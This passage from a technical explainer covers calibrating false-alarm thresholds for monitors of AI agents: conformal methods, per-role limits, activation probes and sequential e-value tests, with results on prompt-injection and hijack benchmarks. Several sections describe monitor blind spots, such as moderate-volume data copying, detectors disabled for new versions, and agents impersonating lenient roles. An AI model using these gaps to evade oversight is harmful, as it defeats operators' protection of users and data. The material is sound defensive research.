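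Consider the score that exactly a share α of all harmless units would exceed. The operator does not know this score, but the threshold is too lenient only if it lies below it. That happens when fewer than r of the m calibration units score above the unknown value. Each unit does so with probability α, so the number of such units follows a binomial distribution, and

probability that the true rate exceeds α = Σ C(m, j) α^j (1 − α)^(m − j), summed over j from 0 to r − 1

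Gao uses an equivalent form based on the beta distribution that Bates and colleagues describe. Here the distribution has parameters r and m − r + 1, and we can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is no higher than its 95th percentile.

Suppose the operator accepts a risk δ of exceeding the budget, such as 5% for 95% confidence. The operator then uses the largest r for which the probability above is at most δ, because a larger r lowers the threshold and improves detection.

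The strictest available threshold is the highest calibration score, with r = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)^m, which is the chance that none of the m units scores in the top share α. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

If the highest score does not meet the requirement, no lower score can, so this is the minimum number of harmless units. The table compares it with the minimum required for the average guarantee that ordinary conformal calibration provides.

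| False-alarm budget | Units needed for the average guarantee | Units needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

This calculation is older than the monitoring of language models. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, applied it to any classifier that produces a score. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a method in which engineers simulate an industrial device, also 59 times, and take the worst result as a limit that covers 95% of outcomes with 95% confidence.

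A threshold calibrated on the minimum number of units is usually stricter than the budget requires. With 59 units and a budget of 5%, the true false-alarm rate averages only 1/60, or 1.7%. The operator detects less in exchange for protection against an unlucky calibration set.

### The price of more confidence

With 100 harmless units and a budget of 5%, ordinary conformal calibration uses the fifth-highest score as its threshold. The false-alarm rate then averages just under 5%, but about 44% of operators would have a true rate above 5%. The 95% guarantee requires the second-highest score. Only about 4% of operators would then exceed the budget, but the average rate falls to 2%, so the monitor is considerably less sensitive than the budget would allow.

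Tong and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 1,000 simulated data sets. On each, they chose the most sensitive threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless examples. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had an actual false-positive rate below 5%. Estimating the rate by cross-validation, which averages it over several parts of the data, did no better.

With more calibration data, the extra confidence leaves less of the false-alarm budget unused. At a budget of 5%, the average false-alarm rate rises from 2% with 100 units to 3.2% with 372 and about 3.9% with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for most purposes, because an ordinary conformal limit of 10% then typically produces a true rate between 8% and 12%. With the same number of points, the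 variation relative to the limit is about three times as large at 1% as at 10%.

With 999 calibration sessions and a 1% limit on false alarms, the stronger guarantee would set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest. The company with 10,000 sessions a day would then average about 50 false alarms a day instead of 100, but it would miss some harmful sessions that scored between the two thresholds. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stronger guarantee when exceeding the limit even once would have serious consequences and the operator has enough calibration data.

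Exchangeability is enough for a limit that holds on average, but the stronger guarantee needs a stronger assumption. Independent draws from one population ensure that a large calibration set resembles that population, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that exchangeability alone does not. Without independence, the session count can be misleading. For example, an operator may learn little more from 299 runs of one scheduled job than from a few.

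The company would collect 299 sessions in about 45 minutes, but these would mostly reflect what its users do at that time of day. A sample spread over several weeks would be more representative. Someone should also check that the sessions are harmless, because at a base rate of 0.1%, 299 unchecked sessions have a 26% chance of including a harmful one.

### Four settings with very different results

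None of Gao's four settings is a sample of a company's real traffic, and two of them involve no agent.

The first setting uses inputs from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025). *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* defines an input as high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences, as when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice. The monitor has to recognise such inputs. In the second setting, the monitor predicts, before a small Llama model has written anything, whether the model will refuse a request. High-stakes inputs and refusals stand in for harm here.

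On AgentDojo, the monitor scores the agent just after it reads an injected instruction and predicts whether the agent will carry it out. In ST-WebAgentBench, agents operate customer-management software in a browser, and the monitor predicts failure before each action. The unit there is a type of task, including all its safe and unsafe variants.

Gao compared monitors that read the visible text, the activations, or both. The table gives results for the monitors that read both, with thresholds set at 95% confidence and rates measured on the test data.

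| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and detection, 5% budget | False alarms and detection, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64.2% | 2.3%, 74.2% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 71.9% | 9.1%, 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 2.6% | 20.0%, 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

The first two monitors stayed within their budgets and detected most of their targets. If 2% of inputs were targets, precision at the 5% setting would be about 66% for high-stakes inputs and 38% for refusals. The 66% figure is based on only a few false alarms. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both budgets. Neither monitor met this requirement, though Gao acknowledges that 80% is not a universal standard.

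In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests had appeared in the training data. On the other 762, the monitor still detected 70.7% of refusals at the 5% setting and 77.4% at the 10% setting.

Activations helped most under the stricter budget. Adding them to the text monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for refusals, but did not improve it on AgentDojo. A model computes its activations from its input, so an ideal reader of the same input would have all the information they contain. The gains came from signals that the probes picked up and Gao's particular text monitors missed.

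### Too few harmless units

On ST-WebAgentBench, the activation monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.874. But Gao had only 23 harmless calibration units, and a guaranteed threshold needs 29 for a 10% false-alarm budget and 59 for 5%. The monitor therefore had no threshold and never raised an alarm. Gao reports these results as abstentions because readers could mistake a false-alarm rate of zero for success.

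The test sessions alone contained 2,237 scored steps, but individual steps cannot replace independent units.

An operator in this position could relax the requirements instead. With 23 units, the highest score supports a budget of 12.2% at 95% confidence, or 10% at 91% confidence. Ordinary conformal calibration would allow a 5% budget, with a 31% chance that the true rate is higher. Whether to abstain depends partly on how much risk the operator accepts. For a monitor that only adds cases to a review queue, 91% confidence may well be enough.

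More calibration data fully solves this problem. Six more harmless task types would have allowed a threshold at the 10% budget, and 36 more would have allowed one at 5%, though neither threshold would have guaranteed good detection.

### Harmful scores that overlap with harmless ones

AgentDojo had 100 harmless calibration units, enough to set a threshold at either budget. But at the 5% setting, one monitor, which averages activations over the agent's whole input, caught none of the 38 cases with a successful attack, although its AUROC was 0.92. With so few cases, its true detection rate could be as high as 9%. The study had planned for at least 40 such cases. Gao's main monitors, which read the text, the activations at the last token, or both, caught one or two of the 38.

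The AUROC of 0.92 compares single attempts, and most successful attacks scored above most harmless attempts. The detection rate depends on a threshold, which was the second-highest of 100 scores, each the highest among one case's harmless attempts. A few harmless attempts with very high scores hardly affect the AUROC, but they can push such a threshold above every attack's score.

Counting several attempts as one unit makes this worse. When Gao recalibrated with one attempt per case, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 successful attacks at the 5% setting. With three attempts it caught 6 of 31, and with ten it caught 2 of 38. But the single-attempt results were unstable. At the 10% setting, the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used.

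More calibration units would do little about overlapping scores. They would bring the threshold closer to the score that exactly 5% of harmless units exceed, but attacks below that score would still go undetected. For the refusal probe at the 5% setting, removing the safety margin altogether raised the share of refusals detected only from 71.9% to 74.8%. The remaining 25% or so still scored too low.

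McKenzie and colleagues found the same weakness at a stricter limit. Their best type of probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but it caught only 43% of high-stakes inputs in the tests when false positives were limited to 1%. The best language-model monitor caught 55%. They conclude that such probes should not be used alone where false positives directly affect users, and suggest using them as a first filter with a much more lenient threshold.

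Training the monitor on more data can reduce the overlap. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended use to the training data significantly improved McKenzie and colleagues' probes. These examples have to include high-stakes inputs, whereas calibration needs only harmless ones. Examples of rare attacks may be much harder to get than harmless examples.

Changing the training objective can also help, but less reliably. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the refusal probe to rank cases well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it detected 81.1% of refusals instead of 77.8%, with fewer false alarms. A separate version for the 5% setting reduced detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

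### A population that has changed

At the 10% setting on AgentDojo, Gao's three main monitors raised false alarms in 14, 15 and 15 of the 75 test cases with harmless attempts, or 18.7% to 20.0%. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores. If calibration and test cases were independent draws from one population, that threshold would produce about 4 false alarms on average, and the chance of 14 or more would be 0.17%, after accounting for random variation in the calibration set.

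Gao concludes that the two populations differ. Both used the same model, code and thresholds, but different user tasks. Dependence between cases may also have contributed. AgentDojo combines each user task with several attacks, and cases that share a user task probably resemble each other. If so, the 100 calibration cases contain less information than 100 independent ones, and large overruns are more common than the calculation suggests. Either way, the conditions for the 95% guarantee did not hold.

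The alarms were also concentrated in the simulated Slack workplace. At the 5% setting, every attack the main monitors caught was there, as were both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-alarm rate was 14.3% in that workplace and 2.7% overall. A company whose agents started doing more of this kind of work could exceed its false-alarm budget even if nothing else changed.

A change in input length can have a much larger effect. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose thresholds using short prompts, then ran the probes on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that relies on the highest token scores wrongly flagged 1.9% of ordinary short prompts but 44% of the long ones. For another, which takes the maximum of a moving average,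 the rate rose from 1.0% to 13.6%. A longer text gives the maximum score more chances to cross a fixed threshold.

A simple average avoided these false alarms, flagging 0.5% of the harmless long prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts and missed 3% of the attacks. They had trained it only on short prompts, so a better way of combining scores reduced the effect of the switch to long prompts without any new data. Training an older design on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

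Updating the agent's model can make the probe itself less effective. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, then tested the same probes after updating the models. Storing the models' weights at lower precision rarely mattered. After fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new examples, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the combinations tested. Drops this large were far more common for a probe that detected personal information than for one that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that looked unsafe.

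To fix this, the operator needs harmless units from the new population. More calibration data from before the change would only make the threshold more precise for the old population. The new units can correct the threshold, but they do not restore detection if the update has also made harmful and harmless scores overlap more. Duan found that the signal usually survived fine-tuning in a slightly different form. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes in a targeted test.

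An operator can detect a change by comparing the number of false alarms on new, verified harmless units with the number expected from calibration, as Gao did with the 75 AgentDojo cases. Duan recommends checking activation monitors after every fine-tuning by default. If the old threshold no longer holds, an operator with a 1% false-alarm budget needs at least 299 new independent harmless sessions from the updated agent to restore the guarantee at 95% confidence.

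## Separate false-alarm limits for each role, user or agent version

A company can stay within its overall false-alarm budget while one group of agents raises alarms all day. Suppose 90% of its 10,000 daily sessions come from agents with a session false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The other 10% come from agents that reconcile accounts, and 20% of their harmless sessions raise an alarm. The pooled rate is

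0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.45%

That is about 245 false alarms a day, and the accounting agents cause 200 of them. A test on 1,040 random harmless sessions would produce about 25 false alarms, and a manager could conclude from that result with 95% confidence that the pooled rate is below about 3.4%. A manager with a 5% limit would see nothing wrong, but reviewers of the accounting agents' alerts would probably stop taking them seriously.

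If a group makes up a share s of harmless sessions, a pooled limit of α allows a false-alarm rate of up to α/s in that group. A 1% limit could allow a rate of 10% in a group with a tenth of those sessions, or 100% in a group with a hundredth. Raising the common threshold to reduce false alarms from the accounting agents is a poor remedy, because it also lowers detection among all the other agents, which already had few false alarms.

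### Calibrating each role on its own sessions

A *role* is a group of sessions that an operator expects to behave alike, such as those of one job, one agent version or one user. The operator can set a different false-alarm limit for each role. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes the standard method, Mondrian conformal prediction. This method divides cases into groups and compares a new case only with calibration cases from its own group. The monitor therefore computes a new session's conformal p-value using only calibration sessions from the same role, and raises an alarm if the p-value is at most that role's limit.

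The false-alarm limit then holds within each role, on average over calibration sets. This requires only that sessions of the same role be exchangeable, so a change in the mix of roles doesn't affect it. If the accounting agents' share of sessions grew from 10% to 20%, the pooled false-alarm rate in the example would rise from 2.45% to 4.4%, but each role's limit would still hold.

Particle physicists have the same problem when they search for unusual events that could indicate new physics. The conformal p-values of ordinary events should average 0.5. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect* (2026) found that a single calibration for six ranges of a measured quantity gave averages from 0.66 in the lowest range to 0.33 in the highest, while calibrating each range separately gave 0.5 in all six. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a robot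 should refuse to act, uses a separate threshold for each task because a shared one gives too little protection on the tasks where violations are most frequent.

The operator has to know which group a session belongs to before deciding whether to raise an alarm. Job, version and user are known by then, but a session's full length isn't if the monitor is supposed to stop an agent midway. The limit can also differ between roles. If the accounting agents' harmless and harmful sessions get similar scores, a 1% limit could make the monitor miss most of the harm they do. An operator might accept more false alarms for those agents or look for a better detector.

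### How much data ten roles need

Before relying on a role's threshold, an operator can test it on new harmless sessions and calculate the highest false-alarm rate that is still plausible. The exact Clopper–Pearson upper bound does this without a normal approximation. If k of n independent sessions raise an alarm, the bound U is the rate at which k or fewer alarms would have a probability of exactly δ:

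Σ C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

The true false-alarm rate is at most U with confidence 1 − δ. If n harmless sessions produce no false alarms, U = 1 − δ^(1/n). With 20 such sessions, we can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is at most 13.9%.

For a single role with a 5% limit, the bound requires at least 59 sessions without a false alarm, the same minimum as in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. With ten roles, each role needs more sessions, because each role's test has its own 5% chance of passing a threshold that is too lenient. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) criticises ordinary group-wise calibration for this reason and adds a Bonferroni-style correction.

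For 95% joint confidence, the operator divides the 5% risk among the ten roles, leaving δ = 0.5% for each:

n ≥ log 0.005 / log 0.95 = 103.3

Each role therefore needs 104 harmless sessions with no false alarms. That number grows slowly as roles are added, but the operator has to reach it for every role.

| Roles certified together | Sessions per role, 5% limit | Sessions in total, 5% limit | Sessions per role, 1% limit |
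|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 299 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,040 | 528 |
| 100 | 149 | 14,900 | 757 |

A company with 10,000 sessions a day produces 1,040 sessions in two and a half hours, but an agent that runs ten times a day needs eleven days to produce even 104. If its developers release a new version every week and each version counts as a new role, no version reaches 104 sessions, because each runs only 70 times before it is replaced.

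A test that requires no false alarms in 104 sessions is also hard to pass. A role with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, well below the limit, would pass only 35% of the time. Allowing one false alarm raises the number of sessions required from 104 to 146.

An operator could avoid failed tests by setting the threshold at the highest of the 104 scores. The false-alarm rate would then average just under 1%, compared with 1.7% for a threshold based on 59 sessions. The joint guarantee also reduces detection somewhat, because it makes each role's threshold stricter than a 5% limit would otherwise require.

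Splitting sessions by several characteristics at once leaves few sessions in each group. Ten jobs, five agent versions and four departments make 200 combinations. Certifying all of them together at 5% would take 162 sessions each, or 32,400 in total. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) studied an alternative for overlapping groups, which calibrates each original group separately and then combines the results. Applied to alarms, this method would flag a session only if its score passed the thresholds for its job, version and department.

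This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit in all 19 groups, because a session raises an alarm only if it passes the threshold of every group it belongs to. The joint guarantee would need 116 sessions in each group. Each session would count towards three groups, so 1,160 sessions would be enough if they were spread evenly. But the method limits false alarms only for each job, version and department, not for each combination. The monitor may also miss more harm than necessary, because every alarm has to pass the strictest of the three thresholds.

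### Borrowing data from other roles

A role needs at least 19 harmless sessions to have its own conformal threshold at a 5% false-alarm limit. Aldirawi and Guo proved that, without assumptions about the scores, this minimum also applies to any other fixed rule that uses only the role's own data and ignores the order of that data. With fewer than 19 sessions, such a rule could guarantee the limit only by never raising an alarm.

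The operator can instead borrow data from other roles. A case study for Stan, a program for statistical modelling, compares three ways to estimate how often each of 18 baseball players gets a hit, based on his first 45 at-bats. Complete pooling assumes that all the players are equally good and gives each the same estimate, 27%. No pooling treats them as unrelated and gives estimates from 17% to 40%. Partial pooling lets the players differ but moves each estimate towards the group average.

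This helps because the best and worst early averages were partly luck in a small sample. Over the rest of the season, the player who started best, at 40%, hit 35%, and the player who started worst, at about 16%, hit 20%.

For false alarms, a simple version of partial pooling is

estimated rate = (k + κφ) / (n + κ)

where φ is the average rate across roles and κ is the number of sessions' worth of weight that the average receives. κ should be large when roles are similar. Suppose a new role has 2 false alarms in 10 sessions, the average rate is 2%, and κ is 50. The estimate is then 5% rather than 20%. That is sensible if the new role resembles the others, but if its true rate is 20%, the formula hides the problem until more data arrive. Unlike the Clopper–Pearson bound, the estimate guarantees nothing about the individual role.

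*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) combines borrowing with a conformal guarantee. The method predicts a range for the next observation in a new group, using a few earlier observations from that group and many from other groups. An operator could apply this to session scores and raise an alarm when a score is above the range.

In a simulation with 20 reference groups of 21 observations each and a 5% error limit, the method gave finite ranges once the new group had 14 observations. The ranges were about a quarter narrower with 20 observations than with 15. An older method that ignores the new group's own data gave only infinite ranges, so it would never raise an alarm.

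The 5% limit holds on average over new groups, so an unusual group can still exceed it. The guarantee also assumes that the groups are exchangeable and that a group's size is independent of its data. The second assumption may well fail for roles in a company, since the busiest agents often do the most routine work. Mallick and colleagues found that moderate violations had little effect in their experiments, but the formal guarantee does not apply when the assumptions are violated.

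### Separate limits for the arguments of a tool call

Pooling rare groups completely is simpler, but the guarantee then covers only the pool, not each group in it. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had to do this in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* when they set separate limits for the arguments of tool calls, the values an agent fills in when it uses a tool. They use "role" to mean an argument's function. The account in a payment is a *target*, a password is a *credential*, and the body of an email is *content*. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably affect the body of an email, but it should never determine the account in a payment.

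Their limits apply to missed attacks rather than false alarms. For each role, they cap the share of arguments that an attacker has changed and the monitor still allows. But pooling the roles hides high error rates in individual roles, just as it does for false alarms. On the InjecAgent benchmark, a monitor with a pooled limit of 10% let through harmful changes in 2.9% of all arguments, yet it missed every attack on a target argument. With separate limits, it missed none.

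The separate limits also produced more false alarms. Across six models on recorded runs, the monitor blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments with separate limits, compared with 16.4% with the pooled limit. If the agent gave up whenever the monitor flagged an argument, it completed 9.9% of its tasks, compared with 35.1% without a defence. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones raised this to 25.2%. The underlying detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.71 for target arguments, so the monitor had to flag many harmless values to meet strict limits on missed attacks.

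Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands because credentials were too rare for a separate limit. A 1% limit with 95% confidence requires about 300 arguments, but the calibration sets contained at most 22 credential arguments per model, and sometimes none. The monitor missed no attacks on credentials in the tests, but the 1% guarantee applies only to the pool as a whole. With GPT-4o, credentials made up roughly 3% of the pooled arguments, so the monitor could allow harmful changes in about a third of credential arguments and still meet the pooled limit.

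The calculation treats arguments as independent, but several from the same session may be related. In that case, Rahman and colleagues recommend counting each session once per role.

### Twelve users with their own profiles

A role can also be a single user, whose past sessions show what is normal for them. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026), from the security company Silverfort, tests whether such profiles reveal that someone else has taken over an agent. It compares them with a monitor that checks each tool call against a plan for the current task.

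A language model writes the plan before the agent reads any outside data. The plan lists the tools the user's request should need, any argument values the request determines, and sometimes the order of the steps. Ordinary code then checks every call. On recorded AgentDojo runs of a 2024 version of GPT-4o, the full check reduced the success rate of attacks from 45.7% to 3.3%.

It also flagged 25% of harmless calls and 40% of harmless tasks. Most tasks were three to five calls long, and independent flags would have affected 58% to 76% of tasks of that length. The actual share was lower because the flags clustered in certain tasks, as the leak detector's flags did in certain sessions.

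Shavit reduced false alarms by treating tools differently according to what they can do. Of the benchmark's 69 tools, 44 only look up the user's own data, and the monitor stopped checking calls to them. In a version of the check without ordering rules, this lowered the share of harmless tasks with at least one flag from 32.9% to 27.6%. Having a reasoning model review the remaining flags lowered it to 21.1%. Neither change let more attacks through at the step where they do harm, though an attack that only reads data could go undetected.

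For the test of user profiles, Shavit combined 20 to 30 AgentDojo tasks into each session, giving sessions of about 51 calls. Twelve simulated users each had their own mix of email, calendar, file and other tasks, and their own working pace. The profiles came from 24 harmless sessions per user. Another 8 served for validation and 20 for testing, and each user also had 20 test sessions for each of three attacks:

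- In a *splice*, another person takes over partway through, and the remaining tasks come from the user with the most different habits.
- In a *drift*, tasks from that other user gradually become more common.
- In a *hijack*, injected instructions cause malicious calls within one or two tasks of an otherwise normal session.

The profile detector compares the last 20 calls with the user's earlier sessions by which tools the agent used, how varied their arguments were and how quickly the calls came. A second version learns what is normal from the current session and can start only at the twentieth call. The table shows the share of attack events each detector caught when it flagged 5% of harmless events.

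| Detector | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile from the user's earlier sessions | 24.2% | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| Profile from the current session | 11.9% | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Plan check | 5.3% | 5.0% | 76.2% |

Flagging events at random would catch 5%, so the plan check was useless against splices and drifts. The new person's requests produce new plans, and the agent's calls fit those plans. The plan check was far better than either profile against hijacks, because the malicious calls are not part of the plan for the user's task.

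When Shavit combined the plan check's results and the profile from earlier sessions in one score, detection of takeovers fell from 24.2% to 19.5% for splices and from 12.8% to 9.1% for drifts. An operator would do better to run the plan check and the profile separately and divide the false-alarm budget between them.

### What 5% of events means for a session

The 5% rate in these tests is per event. If flags were independent, that rate would produce at least one flag in 93% of harmless 51-event sessions. They are not independent, because each profile score covers 20 calls and shares 19 with the previous score, so one unusual stretch of work can produce a long run of flags.

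Harmless sessions contain 51 × 5% = 2.55 flags on average. If each flagged session had 10 flags, about 26% of harmless sessions would raise an alarm. If each had 20, about 13% would. Shavit did not report the session rate, so it could be anywhere from 5% to 100%.

Detection per session may also be better than the table suggests. A spliced session has about 25 events after the takeover. At a detection rate of 24.2%, about six of them raise a flag, compared with an average of 1.2 in 25 harmless events. A threshold on the number of flags might separate spliced sessions from harmless ones reasonably well, depending on how often harmless sessions contain long runs of flags. Counting flags would help much less with hijacked sessions, which have only about two malicious calls each.

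The 5% rate is also an average across all twelve users, so if each produced a twelfth of the harmless events, one user's rate could in theory be as high as 60%. To certify a 5% session limit for all twelve users with 95% joint confidence, each user would need 107 harmless sessions without a false alarm. With the 20 test sessions available, having no false alarms would show only that each user's rate was below 24%.

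The users and their sessions are synthetic, and the attacks worked on an older model. In a small live trial with GPT-5.2, the agent followed none of the injected instructions in 20 attempts, so the trial could not test the defence. Shavit also did not test plans based on a user's permanent job instead of the current request. Such plans might expose a takeover, but only if the attacker asks for work outside that job. A developer who runs an agent-monitoring business reported that declaring which tools an agent may use removed the false alarms in his tests, but also removed all detection of harm done with the declared tools.

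### One budget for five detectors

The open-source library *agentnorm* compares an agent's sessions with past sessions of the same agent and version. Its five detectors flag unusually large results, unusual sequences of calls, access to another customer's data, unfamiliar tools and unusual numbers of calls. According to its documentation, most of the test data are synthetic, and the real data are tens of sessions from one company's system.

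The operator sets one false-alarm budget for all five detectors. If each detector flagged 1% of harmless sessions, together they could flag up to 5%, so to stay within a 1% budget, the software limits each detector to 0.2%. This is the Bonferroni correction applied to detectors instead of events. Dividing sessions among ten roles doesn't require splitting the budget further, because each session belongs to only one role, whereas all five detectors check every session.

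The smaller limits require more data. A threshold that only 0.2% of harmless sessions exceed needs at least 500 calibration sessions. With fewer, the software sets the threshold at the highest calibration score and warns the operator that the false-alarm rate will exceed the budget. With 75 calibration sessions, for example, each detector would have an average false-alarm rate of up to 1/76, or 1.3%, and the five together could reach 6.6%.

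The documentation reports a test on 2,400 harmless synthetic sessions, in which the monitor raised false alarms in 0.7% at a budget of 1%. The developers then planted one anomaly in each session and measured detection at the same thresholds:

| Planted anomaly | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| A tool the agent has never used | 100% |
| Access to another customer's data | 100% |
| The same call ten times in a row | 100% |
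| Three extra copies of normal calls | 98.7% |
| One result 100 times its usual size | 69.3% |
| One result 30 times its usual size | 26.1% |
| One result 10 times its usual size | 4.8% |

The first four anomalies are easy to detect because they rarely occur in the synthetic harmless sessions. Result sizes vary widely even in normal work, so their threshold has to be very high. Even with the false-alarm budget raised to 20%, the monitor detected the tenfold result only 30.7% of the time. An attacker who copies data in moderate amounts would therefore often escape detection. These detection rates are probably too optimistic for attackers who know how the monitor works.

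### New versions with no history

A new agent version has no past sessions to compare with. In its first test on a real agent that was not in the training data, the *agentnorm* monitor raised an alarm in 100% of harmless sessions. The detector for unfamiliar tools flagged every session because all the agent's tools were new to it. The detector for the number of calls flagged 53.6%, and the other three flagged none.

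The developers now treat a new version as a known change rather than an anomaly, and the rules differ by detector. The detectors for result sizes, call sequences and unfamiliar tools can use data from other agents. The detector for access to another customer's data needs no history, because the software can check directly whose data the session is allowed to use. The detector for the number of calls stays off until the new version has enough sessions of its own, because that number depends too much on an agent's job for other agents' data to be useful.

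These changes reduced the false-alarm rate on the unseen agent from 100% to zero. The test used only tens of sessions, so the true rate could be higher. If 30 sessions produced no false alarms, we could be 95% confident only that the rate is below 9.5%.

The fix also made the monitor miss some anomalies. In the later test with planted anomalies, the detectors for call sequences and numbers of calls were both off for new versions, and the monitor caught none of 1,000 sessions with repeated or extra calls. It had caught nearly all of them for known versions. In an earlier test, the monitor had detected all attacks of five types both before and after the change. Those attacks were far from normal behaviour and probably set off several detectors at once, so switching one off made no difference.

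This matters more the longer the detectors stay off. The documentation describes weekly version changes as normal. To collect 500 calibration sessions from each version before it is replaced, an operator would need more than 70 sessions a day. Agents with less traffic would never have all five detectors fully calibrated on their own data. An attacker could also wait for a new release before making an agent repeat its calls.

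Attackers can also imitate new versions and lenient roles. In *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, a standard proposed by the security company CyberSecAI, Sharif (2026) warns that an agent may falsely claim to belong to a group with a more permissive baseline. The proposal requires a trusted authority to sign each group's list of members. It also requires a signed record of every deployment, so that a sudden change in behaviour with no matching record counts as suspicious.

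A version label can also become wrong when a provider changes a model without changing its name. *agentnorm* tests for this by sending the same prompts at different times and comparing the style of the answers. With 50 prompts, the test distinguished every pair of different models in the developers' experiments. With 10, it distinguished one pair only 24% of the time, and with 5 it could never reach the required significance level. When the test finds a change, the operator has to treat the agent as a new version and collect harmless sessions again.

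## E-valuator: checking after every step without adding false alarms

To stop an agent mid-session, an operator has to test the evidence after every event, and each test adds a chance of a false alarm. A fixed conformal threshold on the highest event score avoids that problem but ignores the weaker evidence in the other events. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, December 2025) instead accumulates evidence in a form that an operator can check after every step without adding false alarms.

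### Evidence that starts at 1

The monitor in the earlier example flags 2% of events in harmless sessions and 10% in harmful ones. The evidence of harm starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 0.10/0.02 = 5 because a flag is five times as likely in a harmful session. Each unflagged event multiplies it by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918, because unflagged events are slightly more likely in a harmless session. If events are independent, the evidence always equals the likelihood ratio of the events so far.

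In a harmless session, the average multiplier for the next event is

0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1

In a harmless session, the evidence may go up or down, but it is not expected to grow. Statisticians call such a measure a test martingale. It is the main example of an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that is never negative and whose expected value in a harmless session is at most 1, no matter when the operator stops and looks.

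Ville's inequality, from 1939, turns this property into a limit on false alarms:

probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α in a harmless session ≤ α

To see why, suppose the operator freezes the evidence as soon as it reaches 20. Its average over harmless sessions is still at most 1. If a share q of those sessions reach 20, they contribute at least 20q to that average, so q is at most 1/20, or 5%. This limit holds for any number of checks and any session length. By contrast, as *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out, a Bonferroni correction would need ever stricter thresholds for a monitor that runs indefinitely.

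With a 5% false-alarm budget, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 20. Flags on the first two events are enough, because 5 × 5 = 25. After 20 unflagged events, the evidence has fallen to about 0.18. Two flags in a row then raise it only to 4.6, and a third raises it to about 23. After 50 unflagged events, it takes five flags in a row to raise an alarm.

The table compares this rule with the rule that raises an alarm at the fourth flag, assuming independent events.

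| Rule | False alarms in 50 events | Detection by event 24 | Detection by event 50 | False alarms in 200 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four flags | 1.8% | 21% | 75% | 57% |
| Evidence reaches 20 | 2.0% | 44% | 70% | at most 5% |

The sequential rule detects slightly fewer harmful sessions over 50 events but twice as many in the first 24. The operator can also use it without knowing how long a session will be.

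Multiplying fixed ratios is valid only if events are independent. If harmless flags always come in runs of four, a run that starts within the first 41 events takes the evidence past 20. About 19% of harmless 50-event sessions would then raise an alarm, despite the 5% limit. To prevent this, the monitor has to base each event's ratio on how likely the event is given the earlier ones. A second flag in a run would then add little evidence, because a harmless session would probably have produced it too.

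### Estimating the ratio from a verifier's scores

E-valuator uses the scores that any verifier gives an agent after each step to test whether the session will end in a correct answer. A false alarm here is therefore a successful session that the monitor flags as failing, not a harmless one it flags as malicious. The two can differ greatly, because an agent can fail harmlessly, and a hijacked agent can finish its user's task while also leaking data.

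The evidence after step t is the likelihood ratio of all the verifier's scores so far:

M = probability of the scores in a failing session / probability of the scores in a successful session

Nobody knows these probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio directly. For each step number, they train a logistic regression that takes the scores up to that step and predicts the chance of success, f. If π is the share of all training sessions that succeeded, Bayes' rule gives

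M = ((1 − f) / f) × (π / (1 − π))

For example, if 60% of sessions succeed and the estimated chance of success given the scores so far is 20%, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6. Each regression uses the whole history of scores, so the steps don't have to be independent.

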